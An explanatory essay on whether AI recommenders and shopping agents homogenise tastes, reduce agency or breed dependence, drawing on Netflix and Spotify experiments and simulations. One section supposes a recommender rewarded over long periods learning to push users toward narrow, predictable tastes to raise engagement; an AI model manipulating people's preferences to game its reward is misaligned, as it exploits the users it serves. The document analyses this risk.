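# Risks of cognitive dependence and loss of human decision-making as AI coordinates consumption and production

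## The three worries and how to test them

A person is cognitively dependent on a tool when they cannot do some kind of thinking without it, or can do so only with great difficulty. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because software now takes part in many economic decisions that people used to make alone or with other people's help. Recommender systems rank films, songs and products for each user based on what that user and others chose before. Shopping agents search for goods on a person's behalf, select them and sometimes pay. Other programs suggest rents to landlords, order stock for supermarkets and match drivers with passengers. AI thus coordinates consumption (what people buy and use) and production (what firms make, stock and pay people to do), and critics ask how much people still decide for themselves.

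Their criticism contains three separate worries. The first is homogenisation, which means that people's choices and tastes become more alike. If a few programs advise everybody, everybody may end up watching, buying and eventually wanting the same things. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) explains how this could happen with shopping agents that run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. These models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading models learn from largely overlapping text. Some factors counteract this, including differences between models and the profiles that fit an agent to a particular user.

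Another worry is that people will have less agency, meaning less ability to form their own aims, choose among real options and have their choices affect what happens. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, gives two everyday examples. Someone who deliberately buys fair-trade coffee is exercising judgement, and someone who picks a present for a friend has to think about the friend. When an AI agent does the buying, the coffee and the present may still arrive, but the buyer has had little part in choosing them.

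Another worry is dependence. People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and an organisation that stops employing people with the skill may have nobody to call on. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) warn in *AI4People*, a set of ethical principles for AI in Europe, that losing skills in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could leave a society exposed if the AI malfunctions or someone attacks it.

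Each worry can be true while the other two are false. If a whole town reads the same novel because it topped a list, reading has become more uniform, but everyone was free to pick something else and knows how to find a book without a list. If an app sends a courier a varied mix of jobs but drops any courier who turns one down, the courier has lost control over the working day. The jobs are no more alike than before, though, and the courier, who found customers by telephone until last month, could do so again. A woman's shopping agent might spend ten years buying what she wants, which is never what her neighbours want, and stop whenever she objects. If she can no longer compare two insurance policies herself, she is dependent, although her tastes are her own and the agent has never overruled her. Showing that people have lost control therefore takes separate evidence, beyond the fact that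 everyone hears the same songs.

### Steps in handing over a choice

The systems also differ in how much of a choice they take over. A small purchase, laundry detergent, is enough to show the steps.

A website that ranks detergents makes a recommendation, and the buyer still chooses. In delegation, a person hands the choice itself to someone or something else, with or without a right to review it. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) described a washing machine, designed by Samsung and IBM, that detects when detergent runs low and orders more. The owner picks the algorithm, may set some of its parameters, and willingly leaves the other choices to it.

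In machine allocation, software rather than a person decides who gets which good, job, price or stock. If detergent runs short and a retailer's software decides which customers get a bottle and what each pays, the retailer has delegated that decision, and the customers, who delegated nothing, live with the result. The same program can therefore be on different steps for different people. Rent-setting software may give a landlord a recommendation, which the landlord can reject, while the tenant is only given a price.

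*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates four aspects of delegation: how much of a task the AI carries out, how closely the person works with it, how far it takes the lead, and who holds final authority. A shopper might let an agent do all the searching and fill the basket but insist on approving the payment. The shopper has formally kept control, but whether they have in practice depends on what happens before the approval. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they make the final decision.

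### Brands, brokers and bestseller lists

Hardly any shoppers look at every option, weigh the pros and cons, and decide alone, so that ideal is a poor standard for judging dependence on AI. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) describes the many ways in which people avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. People adopt rules, such as "whenever the bill is under $50, pay cash". They adopt presumptions, such as shopping at a favourite grocery store, which hold until something unusual turns up. They also delegate decisions to a knowledgeable friend or a government agency.

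These strategies differ in how much thought they require, when, and from whom. A rule takes thought in advance and almost none at the moment of choice. Tossing a coin takes little thought at any time but leads to more mistakes. Delegating usually takes little effort because someone else has to decide. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit treat the choice between such strategies as a trade-off between the effort of deciding and the number and seriousness of errors. On that view, a person who refuses to weigh everything may be behaving sensibly.

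Consumer markets have long supplied delegates of this sort. A brand saves the customer from examining each tin. A shop's buyer decides which few of the many available products reach the shelf. A broker picks the insurance policy, and a bestseller list points customers towards what others have bought. *Choice, calculation, and consumer empowerment* argues that consumers inevitably rely on choice architectures (the way someone has arranged the options) and on tools for calculation, so giving people a choice does not free them from outside influence.

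An AI system should therefore be compared with whatever did the job before it, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argue that common recommenders can concentrate sales on popular products, because they rely on past sales and ratings and cannot recommend a product with little history. But they add that sales can become more diverse where a recommender replaces a bestseller list, since the list favours popular products even more. Comparing the recommender with shoppers who had no guidance might lead to the opposite conclusion.

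Conflicts of interest are not new either. Reusens and colleagues describe the shopping agent as a case of the principal–agent problem, in which one party decides for another, knows only part of what the other wants, and may serve different objectives. A broker on commission fits the same description. There is also a case against making people choose. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that forcing a decision on someone who would rather leave it to others can itself be paternalistic, and that whether to insist on active choice depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. In *Brave New World?* (2025), Sunstein argues that AI "choice engines" might help consumers overcome poor information and their own biases while preserving their autonomy.

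The new delegates can still do harm. A shop buyer with dull taste affected only that shop's customers, but a single AI model can choose for customers of thousands of shops. Reusens and colleagues leave open what happens when large populations of agents update at the same time. Weighing decision costs against error costs one purchase at a time can also miss a gradual harm. Each act of delegation may save effort and avoid a mistake, but the person may slowly lose the ability to choose, with a loss too small to notice in any single purchase.

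### Delegating a choice and losing the ability to choose

Writers on consumer autonomy disagree about what it is, and under some definitions, whether consumers have it is settled before anyone looks at a case. Wertenbroch and colleagues, quoted in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, define it as the ability to make and carry out decisions on one's own, "free from external influences imposed by other agents". Taken strictly, this means that anyone who has seen an advertisement or asked a shop assistant for advice lacks autonomy. *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services* uses a looser idea, under which people can accept influence and remain autonomous as long as they see themselves as keeping ultimate authority over the decision.

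The looser idea is more usable, but it concerns perception, and people can feel in control when they are not. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) discusses how the maker of a self-driving car might keep its customers from feeling that they have given up their autonomy. The maker could assure them that they may still take the wheel, or let them customise the driving style. Either might make customers feel in control, but only the option of taking the wheel lets them reverse the delegation.

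Floridi and colleagues build their "decide-to-delegate" model on that difference. In this model, people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may give up a decision when a strong reason, such as better results, outweighs the loss of control, but they should always be able to take it back. Floridi and colleagues call this "deciding to decide again". Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control. On this model, people may delegate a great deal without losing any autonomy that matters, because they chose to delegate and can reverse that choice.

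Floridi and colleagues ask only that delegation be overridable "in principle", which is a weak requirement. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly can still switch off the autopilot. Taking a choice back requires permission, a burden the person can bear and enough skill to do the job afterwards, and any of these can disappear while the others remain. The worries about agency and dependence are separate, but each can make the other worse. For example, people who lose the skill to do a job may be unable to use a right of override that nobody has formally removed. Floridi and colleagues also observe that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is unequally distributed across society. A customer with savings and spare time can stop using a bad system more easily than someone with neither.

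This distinction makes some of the more alarming statements look less secure. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) presents a scenario in which people accept relief from the fatigue of deciding and become "happy slaves" to a far more capable AI, which picks their dinner, their partner, their job and their vote. It adds that citizens without autonomy are incapable of choosing what to buy. But letting a machine pick dinner does not in itself make someone incapable of picking it. The claim that long delegation would have this effect is a prediction. It could turn out to be right, but it needs evidence about skills and habits.

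Delegating tasks can increase a person's freedom as well as restrict it. In *Strangers in the Room* (2020), a study of smart homes, one participant feared that leaving tasks to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, would restrict his freedom to choose what to eat or watch. Another thought that delegating tasks could let people keep living independently. The paper explains the disagreement using two ideas of liberty, freedom from interference and the ability to take control of one's own life. For a person with a cognitive impairment, the device may interfere with small choices but also make it possible to choose to stay at home, which is a larger one.

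*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency, the power to act effectively, from autonomy, having priorities that originate in oneself. A shopper who efficiently buys everything on a list that a recommender supplied has agency in this sense but may lack autonomy. The broader definition of agency above covers both, so a system can damage agency by blocking a choice or by shaping the aims behind it, which is harder to detect.

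### Measuring sameness

Whether choices grow alike is partly a matter of arithmetic. Individual diversity is how varied one person's own consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how evenly everyone's consumption, added together, is spread over the available items. A convenient measure for both is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which, as *Behind Recommender Systems* (2023) notes, economists commonly use for market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares:

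$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of purchases that goes to item $i$. If everything goes to one item the index is 1, and if purchases spread evenly over very many items it is close to 0. A higher HHI therefore means less diversity.

Four people each buy only their favourite book, and each has a different favourite. Each person's HHI is $1^2 = 1$. Each book makes up a quarter of the group's purchases, so the aggregate HHI is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. A recommender then introduces all four to the same bestseller, and each person splits their spending equally between the bestseller and their favourite. Each person's HHI falls to $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The bestseller now makes up half of the group's purchases and each favourite an eighth, so the aggregate HHI rises to $0.5^2 + 4 \times 0.125^2 = 0.3125$. The four people's purchases have become more alike even though each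 person now buys a wider variety of books.

All four could truthfully report that the recommender had broadened their reading. Fleder and Hosanagar pointed out that a recommender can push each person towards new products while pushing similar people towards the same ones. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) describes a simpler case, in which a system shows everyone the same varied list. Individual diversity is then high, but aggregate diversity need not be.

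The aggregate index also misses something. Suppose the four people drop the bestseller and each splits their spending equally among the four original favourites.

| What each person buys | Individual HHI | Aggregate HHI | Different books sold | Overlap between any two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own favourite | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | None |
| Half favourite, half common bestseller | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 5 | Half |
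| A quarter of each of the four favourites | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | Everything |

The aggregate HHI is 0.25 again, the same as when no two people had a book in common, although all four now buy identical baskets. Counting the different books sold also fails to detect this change, since the count rises when the bestseller arrives. Detecting homogenisation also requires comparing people with each other. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) places genres on a numerical scale, calculates the average genre of each user's consumption, and takes the variance of those averages across users. It measures the breadth of each user's own consumption separately.

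Other researchers prefer the Gini coefficient, which is also used to study income inequality. Applied to sales, it is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) computes a collective version from the total consumption of each item. Gini and HHI figures are not interchangeable, because adding a thousand titles that nobody buys raises a Gini coefficient calculated over a shop's whole catalogue but leaves the HHI unchanged.

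What researchers count also matters. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, defines individual diversity in terms of the list a system recommends. People may ignore most of a varied list, so testing the worry directly requires records of what they went on to watch or buy.

### Four questions for every case

These distinctions yield four questions to put to any system, from a film recommender to an automated warehouse.

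1. Who makes the final choice? If software makes it, or a person approves whatever appears, that supports the agency worry. If a person looks at real alternatives and sometimes takes one, that counts against it. A high rate of approval is ambiguous, because people may accept suggestions that are good or may have stopped looking. The question also needs a separate answer for each party, the tenant as well as the landlord.

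2. Can the person refuse or override at a bearable cost? The cost may be money, time, lost work or an awkward conversation with a manager. Where it is high, the agency worry stands even if the rules describe the person as free to refuse. Where it is low, the worry weakens even if software makes nearly all the choices, provided the person knows enough to tell when to step in.

3. Do outcomes grow more alike? The homogenisation worry gains support if differences between people shrink by more than they would have under the older tool, whether that was a bestseller list or a shop buyer. It loses support if those differences hold steady or widen. More variety within each person's basket settles nothing, as the four readers show. And uniform purchases are not yet uniform tastes, since people may buy the same thing only because they saw the same thing. To show that tastes have changed, one would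 want to see what people choose away from the system.

4. Could people manage if the system stopped? An outage or an experiment that withdraws the tool gives the most direct evidence. Almost everyone does worse without a useful tool, and a drop from assisted performance proves only that the tool helped. The dependence worry needs people to do worse than they did before they had it, or worse than similar people who never used it, or to find that the alternatives have gone. If they soon recover their old level at modest cost, the worry loses most of its force. For a firm the question turns on fallback capacity, the people, skills and procedures that could take over. A supermarket chain whose newer managers have never written an order by hand may still cope, if it has kept a few who have.

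## Recommendations on Netflix and Spotify

Netflix and Spotify subscribers pay a flat fee, so trying a suggestion takes only time, and anyone who dislikes the suggestions can search for another title. Because users can easily refuse recommendations and make the final choice themselves, the risk to their agency is mild. Homogenisation is the more serious worry, and researchers with access to both companies' data have tested it in randomised experiments.

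### How a recommender learns from past choices

A recommender can work from records of what people play or group together, without understanding films or music. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre et al., 2020) describes how Spotify did this with songs. A program went through more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, and learned to predict each song from the songs around it. It gave every song 40 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, and songs that often share a playlist ended up close together. For example, "Yesterday" by the Beatles is near John Lennon's "Imagine". The average position of all the songs a person has played gives a profile of their taste, and a recommender can look for other songs near that position.

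Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix relied on about ten years ago, gives every viewer and every title a short list of numbers. To predict how much a viewer will like a title, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Newer systems also take into account the order in which a viewer watched titles. Netflix's software then chooses and orders the rows on the home page and ranks the titles within each row. The company trains it on signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as stand-ins for whether a subscriber will stay.

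Trouble starts with titles that few people have watched. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, set out a simple model of the problem. A viewer's liking for a title is the title's general popularity, $\mu_j$, plus a personal component, which is positive if this viewer likes the title more than most people do. The recommender knows the popularity but has only a noisy signal, $\eta_{ij}$, of the personal component. Its best estimate of the viewer's liking is

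$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\alpha_j\sigma^2}{1+\alpha_j\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much personal tastes vary and $\alpha_j$ is the precision of the signal. Precision rises with the amount of data about the title and with the quality of the technology. When there is little data, $w_j$ is close to 0, and the estimate falls back on popularity.

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1, a hit film has a popularity of 1 and a small documentary has a popularity of 0. A viewer's history suggests a strong personal liking for the documentary, a signal of 2, and nothing either way about the hit. If the signal's precision is 0.5, its weight is 1/3 and the documentary scores about 0.67. The hit scores 1, so the recommender shows it. If the precision is 2 and the viewer's taste is the same, the weight is 2/3, the documentary scores about 1.33, and the recommender shows the documentary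 instead.

Researchers call this tilt towards well-known items popularity bias. It is reasonable, since a person suggesting a film to a near-stranger would also choose something well known. But it disadvantages viewers with unusual tastes and the makers of the films they would have liked.

Retraining can turn the tilt into a feedback loop. The recommender puts the hit at the top of the page, and more people play it because they see it first. When engineers retrain the system on records of those plays, the hit looks more popular than before and the system has better information about who likes it, while the documentary has gained no data. The system then favours the hit more strongly. Engineers cannot tell from the records alone whether people played the hit because they liked it best or because it was on top.

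Deliberate exploration and better technology both work against the loop. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, note that Netflix's system varies some of its recommendations at random to learn from the results. Better technology gets a more precise signal from the same data. If the model is right, improving a recommender should therefore move its suggestions away from the hits.

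### The Netflix experiment

Aridor and colleagues tested that prediction on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the test. The treatment group had the version most subscribers use, which engineers kept updating. These routine updates changed the models' design and training, the weight given to different user actions, the input data, and the rankers for particular parts of the interface. None targeted titles by popularity.

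The researchers sorted titles by number of plays. They called the top 5% superstars, the bottom 50% the long tail, and everything in between the middle tail. Recommendations moved from the superstars to the middle tail, and plays followed. The long tail hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data on such titles and the small number of people who would rank one first. The concentration index (HHI) fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The smaller fall for plays suggests that people did not just play whatever appeared on the home page. They could still search for the hits or continue a series they had already started.

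Subscribers with the improving recommender also played 1.2% more distinct titles, made 0.62% more plays in total, and watched for 0.37% more hours. These changes are small, but they came from two months of ordinary engineering and persisted throughout the test.

Reliance on recommendations rose too. The share of sessions in which the first play came from a recommendation went up by 0.5%, and plays per visit rose by 0.47%. This is weak evidence of dependence, because people naturally use recommendations more when they improve, and they can still search. But it does suggest that each improvement leaves people with slightly less reason to look for something themselves.

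The evidence on the quality of viewing is mixed. The number of positive ratings rose by 0.57%, and people watched 1.3% more titles for a substantial time (15, 30 or 45 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter). But positive ratings fell slightly as a share of all titles played, and so did the share of titles watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to start extra titles that they liked less, which is plausible because match quality drops as a person plays more titles. But when the researchers tried to adjust for these extra plays, they could not establish whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches than the old ones.

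All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, and Netflix has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads attention around. Outsiders could not have run the experiment, so the findings call for caution more than dismissal. A more basic limitation is that the control group also had a sophisticated personalised recommender, only a slightly older one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of two months of improvement and cannot show how people would choose with no recommender. A lower HHI also does not prove that any two people's viewing has become less alike.

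### Putting an older system in its place

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated what people would watch under quite different recommendation systems. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of about 2 million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal has an intrinsic part, which depends on the user's viewing history, and a bonus if the title is recommended. Netflix's recommendations are partly random, which helps separate the two. The researchers could then change the list of recommendations and predict what people would watch.

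| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. The middle row is in effect a bestseller list, and it supports Fleder and Hosanagar's point that our judgement of a recommender depends on what it replaced. Netflix's current system spreads viewing far more widely than a bestseller list would, but concentrates it a little more than random picks would. Surprisingly, matrix factorisation (last row) concentrates viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits, even though it is a personalised method. The old fear that personalised recommendations would favour blockbusters looks reasonable for the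 systems of that time.

The exact figures are uncertain. The 37.5% may exaggerate how bad the older recommenders were, because the researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation that Netflix never ran. They checked their model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, for groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing correlated at 0.86 with the real ones. But those changes were about as large as the ones in Netflix's routine tests, and much smaller than filling every home page with random titles. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates of lost engagement are probably too low, because viewers would stop trusting a bad recommender. Five of the six authors held a financial stake in Netflix, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

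With those cautions, the 16% figure is the closest available answer to whether people could manage if the system stopped. They would watch somewhat less, but would mostly still find something. A drop in viewing is primarily a loss for Netflix, and it does not show that people have become worse at choosing films.

The model also helps estimate how far the recommender steers people. Someone who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of that gap to selection, because the system picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 41.9% arises because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. The remaining 6.8% is the effect of recommending the title to an average user. On these estimates, about half of the apparent influence is accurate prediction,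 and the rest is real influence, mostly on people who were already inclined to watch.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An older experiment had a less reassuring result for individual listeners. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries for two weeks in spring 2019. None had streamed a podcast on Spotify before. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home page. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details.

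Personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, because more people tried podcasts. Listeners also became less alike. Aggregate diversity, the distance between each listener's mix of categories (such as comedy, sport or true crime) and the average mix, rose by 5.96%. Individual diversity fell by 11.51%, meaning the average listener who received suggestions spread their listening over fewer categories or less evenly. Holtz and colleagues compare this pattern to Balkanisation.

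The 11.51% figure covers only people who streamed at least one podcast. The personalised shelf drew in people who would otherwise have streamed none, so the two groups of listeners were not strictly comparable, and Holtz and colleagues call the figure non-causal. They also estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw. Diversity fell for this group too, but that estimate relies on guessing who belonged to it from their age, gender and how long they had been on Spotify.

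Users also listened very little, with those in the control group streaming an average of 0.077 podcasts each. The shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast. Some podcasts carry several category tags, so part of the fall may only reflect the treatment group choosing shows with fewer tags. This evidence falls far short of showing that a listener has become trapped in a narrow taste.

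Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in music, using the listening histories of more than 100 million Spotify users. Songs that people looked up or had saved themselves were typically much more varied than songs an algorithm picked for them. People whose listening broadened over time tended to do so by moving away from the algorithm's picks. But these are correlations, and people may choose algorithmic playlists when they already want to hear similar songs.

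### Two simulated years

A test that lasts two weeks, or even 60 days, gives a feedback loop little time to develop, so *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates two years of choices, starting from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. Active users pick items on each simulated day. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, a user takes an item from the recommender's top 20; otherwise, the user chooses alone. Every month, the program retrains the recommender on the choices made so far. The researchers tried eight recommendation algorithms and five adoption rates, from 0, where everyone ignores the recommender, to 1, where everyone always follows it.

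In the Amazon records, purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. Under the SpectralCF algorithm, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Under three of the algorithms, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. The Last.fm results were much milder. Overlap rose by about 15% at most, and it fell slightly under another algorithm, ItemKNN.

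The results for individuals are harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, reported that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* calls such increases illusory, because individual diversity fell steadily over the months at any given adoption rate.

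That conclusion seems too strong. The paper reports that diversity fell at all adoption rates, and the rates it tested include zero. If diversity also falls among simulated users who never take a recommendation, the recommender cannot be the whole cause. To isolate its effect, users who follow it must be compared with users who do not, at the same date. In that comparison, individual consumption at the end of the two years was more diverse at higher adoption rates, clearly for Last.fm and under several algorithms for Amazon.

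The rule simulated users follow when choosing alone may explain much of the decline. It draws 40% of a user's options from items popular with everyone, 40% from items that user has chosen most often, and 20% from unfamiliar items. The formula that scores these options has terms for the user's general activity, an item's popularity, its rarity and random noise, but none for what the particular user likes about the item. Users simulated this way may well repeat past choices and pick popular items with or without a recommender.

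The samples are also small and selective. The Amazon customers volunteered their purchase histories, and the researchers kept only people who were active for at least three months of every year. Such a simulation is more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting what will happen to Amazon's customers. On the same Amazon records, ItemKNN sent more purchases to mid-ranked and niche items, while SpectralCF concentrated purchases almost entirely on the top items. A platform's choice of algorithm may therefore matter more than whether it has a recommender.

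### Why the results can all be true

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study compared. The Spotify study compared personalised lists with lists of the most popular podcasts in each user's demographic group. The ten most popular podcasts among Spanish women in their early thirties may well include comedy, news and true crime, and every woman in that group saw the same mix. With personalised lists, one might get mostly comedy and another mostly news, so each woman's recommendations become less varied and differ more from those of the others. The Netflix study compared a good personalised system with a slightly better one, which found suitable titles that the older version had missed.

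The studies also counted different things. Netflix viewers played more distinct titles, but someone who goes from ten crime series to eleven has added a title without adding a category. Holtz and colleagues counted categories, so that viewer would not have changed on their measure. People could therefore watch more titles from fewer categories while viewing across the whole audience becomes more spread out.

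A field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), which Holtz and colleagues discuss, found nearly the reverse of the Spotify result. Introducing a recommender lowered aggregate diversity and left individual diversity the same or higher. Popularity bias may explain the difference. A recommender with poor information about individual tastes sends people to the same hits, while one with better information sends them to different items.

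The field experiments deserve more weight than the simulations because real people made the choices. They suggest that better personalisation on large platforms with plenty of data spreads consumption across more titles, and the podcast experiment suggests it also makes people's listening less alike. Homogenisation is a greater concern with cruder recommenders and catalogues with little data. The evidence that individuals' own consumption narrows is weaker, but Netflix and Spotify have done least to allay that concern.

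### Changed choices and changed tastes

All these results concern what people play, which can change while their tastes stay the same. Someone who watches a crime series because it was at the top of the page may go back to comedies as soon as the recommender changes. A new taste for crime stories would last longer, and might lead them to look for crime novels in a bookshop.

The Netflix studies cannot detect a change of taste. In the model used by Aridor and colleagues, each viewer's liking for each title is fixed, and a recommendation only adds a bonus to it. Zielnicki and colleagues let predicted preferences change with viewing history. But someone who watches several crime series may have come to want more after watching one, or may have liked them all along, and the researchers did not set out to separate these explanations.

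In the two-week podcast experiment, the treatment group also streamed 10.47% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search and the user's own library. Among people who listened that way, individual diversity was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people who found a podcast on the shelf went back to it through search or their library.

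The follow-up suggests that the change did not last. The researchers tracked the same users until mid-July 2019, and the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the test, in some cases to nothing. This was true of the podcasts people sought out for themselves as well as the ones Spotify recommended. However, Spotify briefly removed the shelf after the test and gave everyone the personalised version in late May, which would have brought the groups together anyway. The early fading is therefore the informative part of the follow-up. It shows that one short exposure to a shelf of podcasts had little lasting effect, but it is weak evidence about the effects of ten years of daily recommendations.

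One longer-run clue comes from music. In *Playing to the Algorithm*, an economic study of Spotify's influence on the songs that record companies release, Schnidman (2025) found that listeners' preferences for song length had not changed significantly as songs became shorter. Length is a single, fairly superficial characteristic, but this is a case in which people's tastes apparently did not change with what they heard.

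### Rewarding a system for predictable users

In theory, some recommenders would also benefit from changing people's tastes, even if nobody intended it. A system rewarded for engagement can do better if it predicts people more accurately or if they become easier to predict.

A hypothetical viewer has varied tastes, and a recommender finds something they will play on half of all evenings, or 50 out of 100. If it instead pushed crime series, the viewer might play one on only 30% of the first 20 evenings, but then acquire the habit and play one on 80% of the remaining 80. That would make 6 plays plus 64, or 70 in total. A system that maximises plays one evening at a time would never do this, because on the first evening a crime series has a 30% chance of being played, compared with 50% for its usual recommendation. A system that maximises plays over all 100 evenings would do it if it discovered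 the strategy. Lengthening the period over which a company rewards its recommender therefore creates an incentive to change users' tastes, even though it sounds like a way to serve their lasting satisfaction.

The argument holds only if exposure can change tastes, the reward covers a long enough period for that change to increase it, and the system can find the strategy. The algorithm need not plan ahead to meet the last condition. Engineers test many versions of a recommender and keep the ones that raise engagement. If one version happens to make viewers more predictable, and the test runs long enough for that to raise engagement, they may keep it without knowing why it did better.

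Netflix trains its recommender on signals it chose as proxies for whether members stay, so its design takes the long run into account. The experiments described above do not test whether the system has ever gained by changing anyone's taste. Even if members became more predictable, that alone would be weak evidence that their tastes had changed. If a recommender shows someone only crime series, its predictions will be confirmed because those are the easiest series for that person to play, even if the person's taste has not changed.

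Anderson and colleagues report evidence both for and against this argument. In a randomised test on Spotify, ranking songs by how well they matched a listener's taste helped listeners with narrow tastes much more than those with broad tastes. This supports the premise that narrow listeners are easier to please today. But among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify. If broad taste causes loyalty, a company that looks far enough ahead should want its listeners to explore, contrary to the argument's conclusion. The difference may instead arise because people who love music tend to be both loyal and wide-ranging, in which case it wouldn't show whether encouraging exploration increases loyalty.

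### Songs made for the recommender

A recommender can change what everybody hears without changing anyone's taste, by changing what producers make. The average length of songs on the Hot 100, Billboard's American singles chart, has been falling, and the decline sped up in the 2010s. Schnidman estimates that the arrival of streaming and recommender systems was associated with a drop of 40 seconds. *Music Ex Machina* (2025), a doctoral thesis and earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract that they "led to" the drop. The later paper reports only a correlation, which is the safer claim.

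Spotify's payment rule, rather than its recommendations, could explain why songs have become shorter. Spotify pays for any play that lasts more than 30 seconds and divides the money according to each song's share of those plays. A two-minute song earns as much per play as a four-minute one, and a listener can play twice as many in the same time. Record companies would therefore have had a reason to shorten songs even if Spotify had never recommended anything.

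Schnidman modeled the whole market using listening data from the summer of 2018, then changed only the recommendations to isolate their effect. With random recommendations, new songs would be 33 seconds longer on average and more varied in length. But fewer songs would cover their costs, and listeners would be 4% worse off by the model's measure of welfare. With recommendations based purely on popularity, songs would be 12 seconds shorter than they are now and listeners 13% worse off. So Spotify's recommender appears to have made songs more alike in length but benefited listeners overall, partly because more songs get released.

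The 33-second estimate depends on some bold assumptions. Schnidman could not observe Spotify's algorithm and inferred its preferences from which songs people played to the end, because Spotify reportedly rewards songs that listeners complete. Long songs are harder to finish, so this method is likely to find a preference for short ones. The model also estimates which songs released in the first nine months of 2018 would still have been profitable under a different system, but it leaves out the songs that musicians would have written for that system. Algorithmic playlists and radio accounted for only about 18% of the listening in the sample. However, Schnidman reports that music executives confirm the general direction and say they have released shorter, more danceable songs to suit the recommender.

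On Netflix, the incentive may be to produce more variety. If better recommendations keep bringing viewers to moderately popular titles, as Aridor and colleagues found, funding such titles becomes more worthwhile and betting on blockbusters less necessary. Producers seem to adapt to whatever a recommender rewards, which can be either similar or varied work.

Either way, the effect reaches people who never use the recommender. A listener can easily avoid Spotify's suggestions by searching for each song by name, but can still choose only from the songs that record companies decided to release. If those songs are shorter because of the recommender, this listener gets shorter songs too.

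## AI agents that choose what to buy

Netflix suggests films, but the subscriber still chooses what to watch. A shopping agent can also make the purchase, so the buyer may never see the options it rejected. Mistakes are also more serious, since a bad washing machine wastes several hundred dollars rather than an evening. However many shoppers use agents, the effect on markets will depend heavily on what the agents choose when users have told them very little.

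### From a short request to a purchase

A shopping agent is a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser. If someone types "buy me headphones", the model turns the request into a search query and enters it on a retailer's site. It reads the results as a screenshot or as structured data from the shop, compares titles, prices, ratings and review counts, and picks a product. It then puts the product in the basket and, if the user allows it, pays.

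A shopper who tells an agent "buy me headphones" hasn't specified a budget, whether a rating of 4.7 instead of 4.5 is worth another $15, or whether the headphones are for a gym or a library. The agent fills these gaps with defaults that its training happened to produce. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract, because nobody can list in advance what they would want in every case. It is therefore up to the agent's designers to decide how it fills the gaps and when it stops to ask.

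Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, compare AI assistants that draw up a shortlist with agents that pick one product and ask only for approval. A buyer can refuse the agent's pick with almost no effort, but has little reason to do so after seeing only that product.

### Eight products on a page

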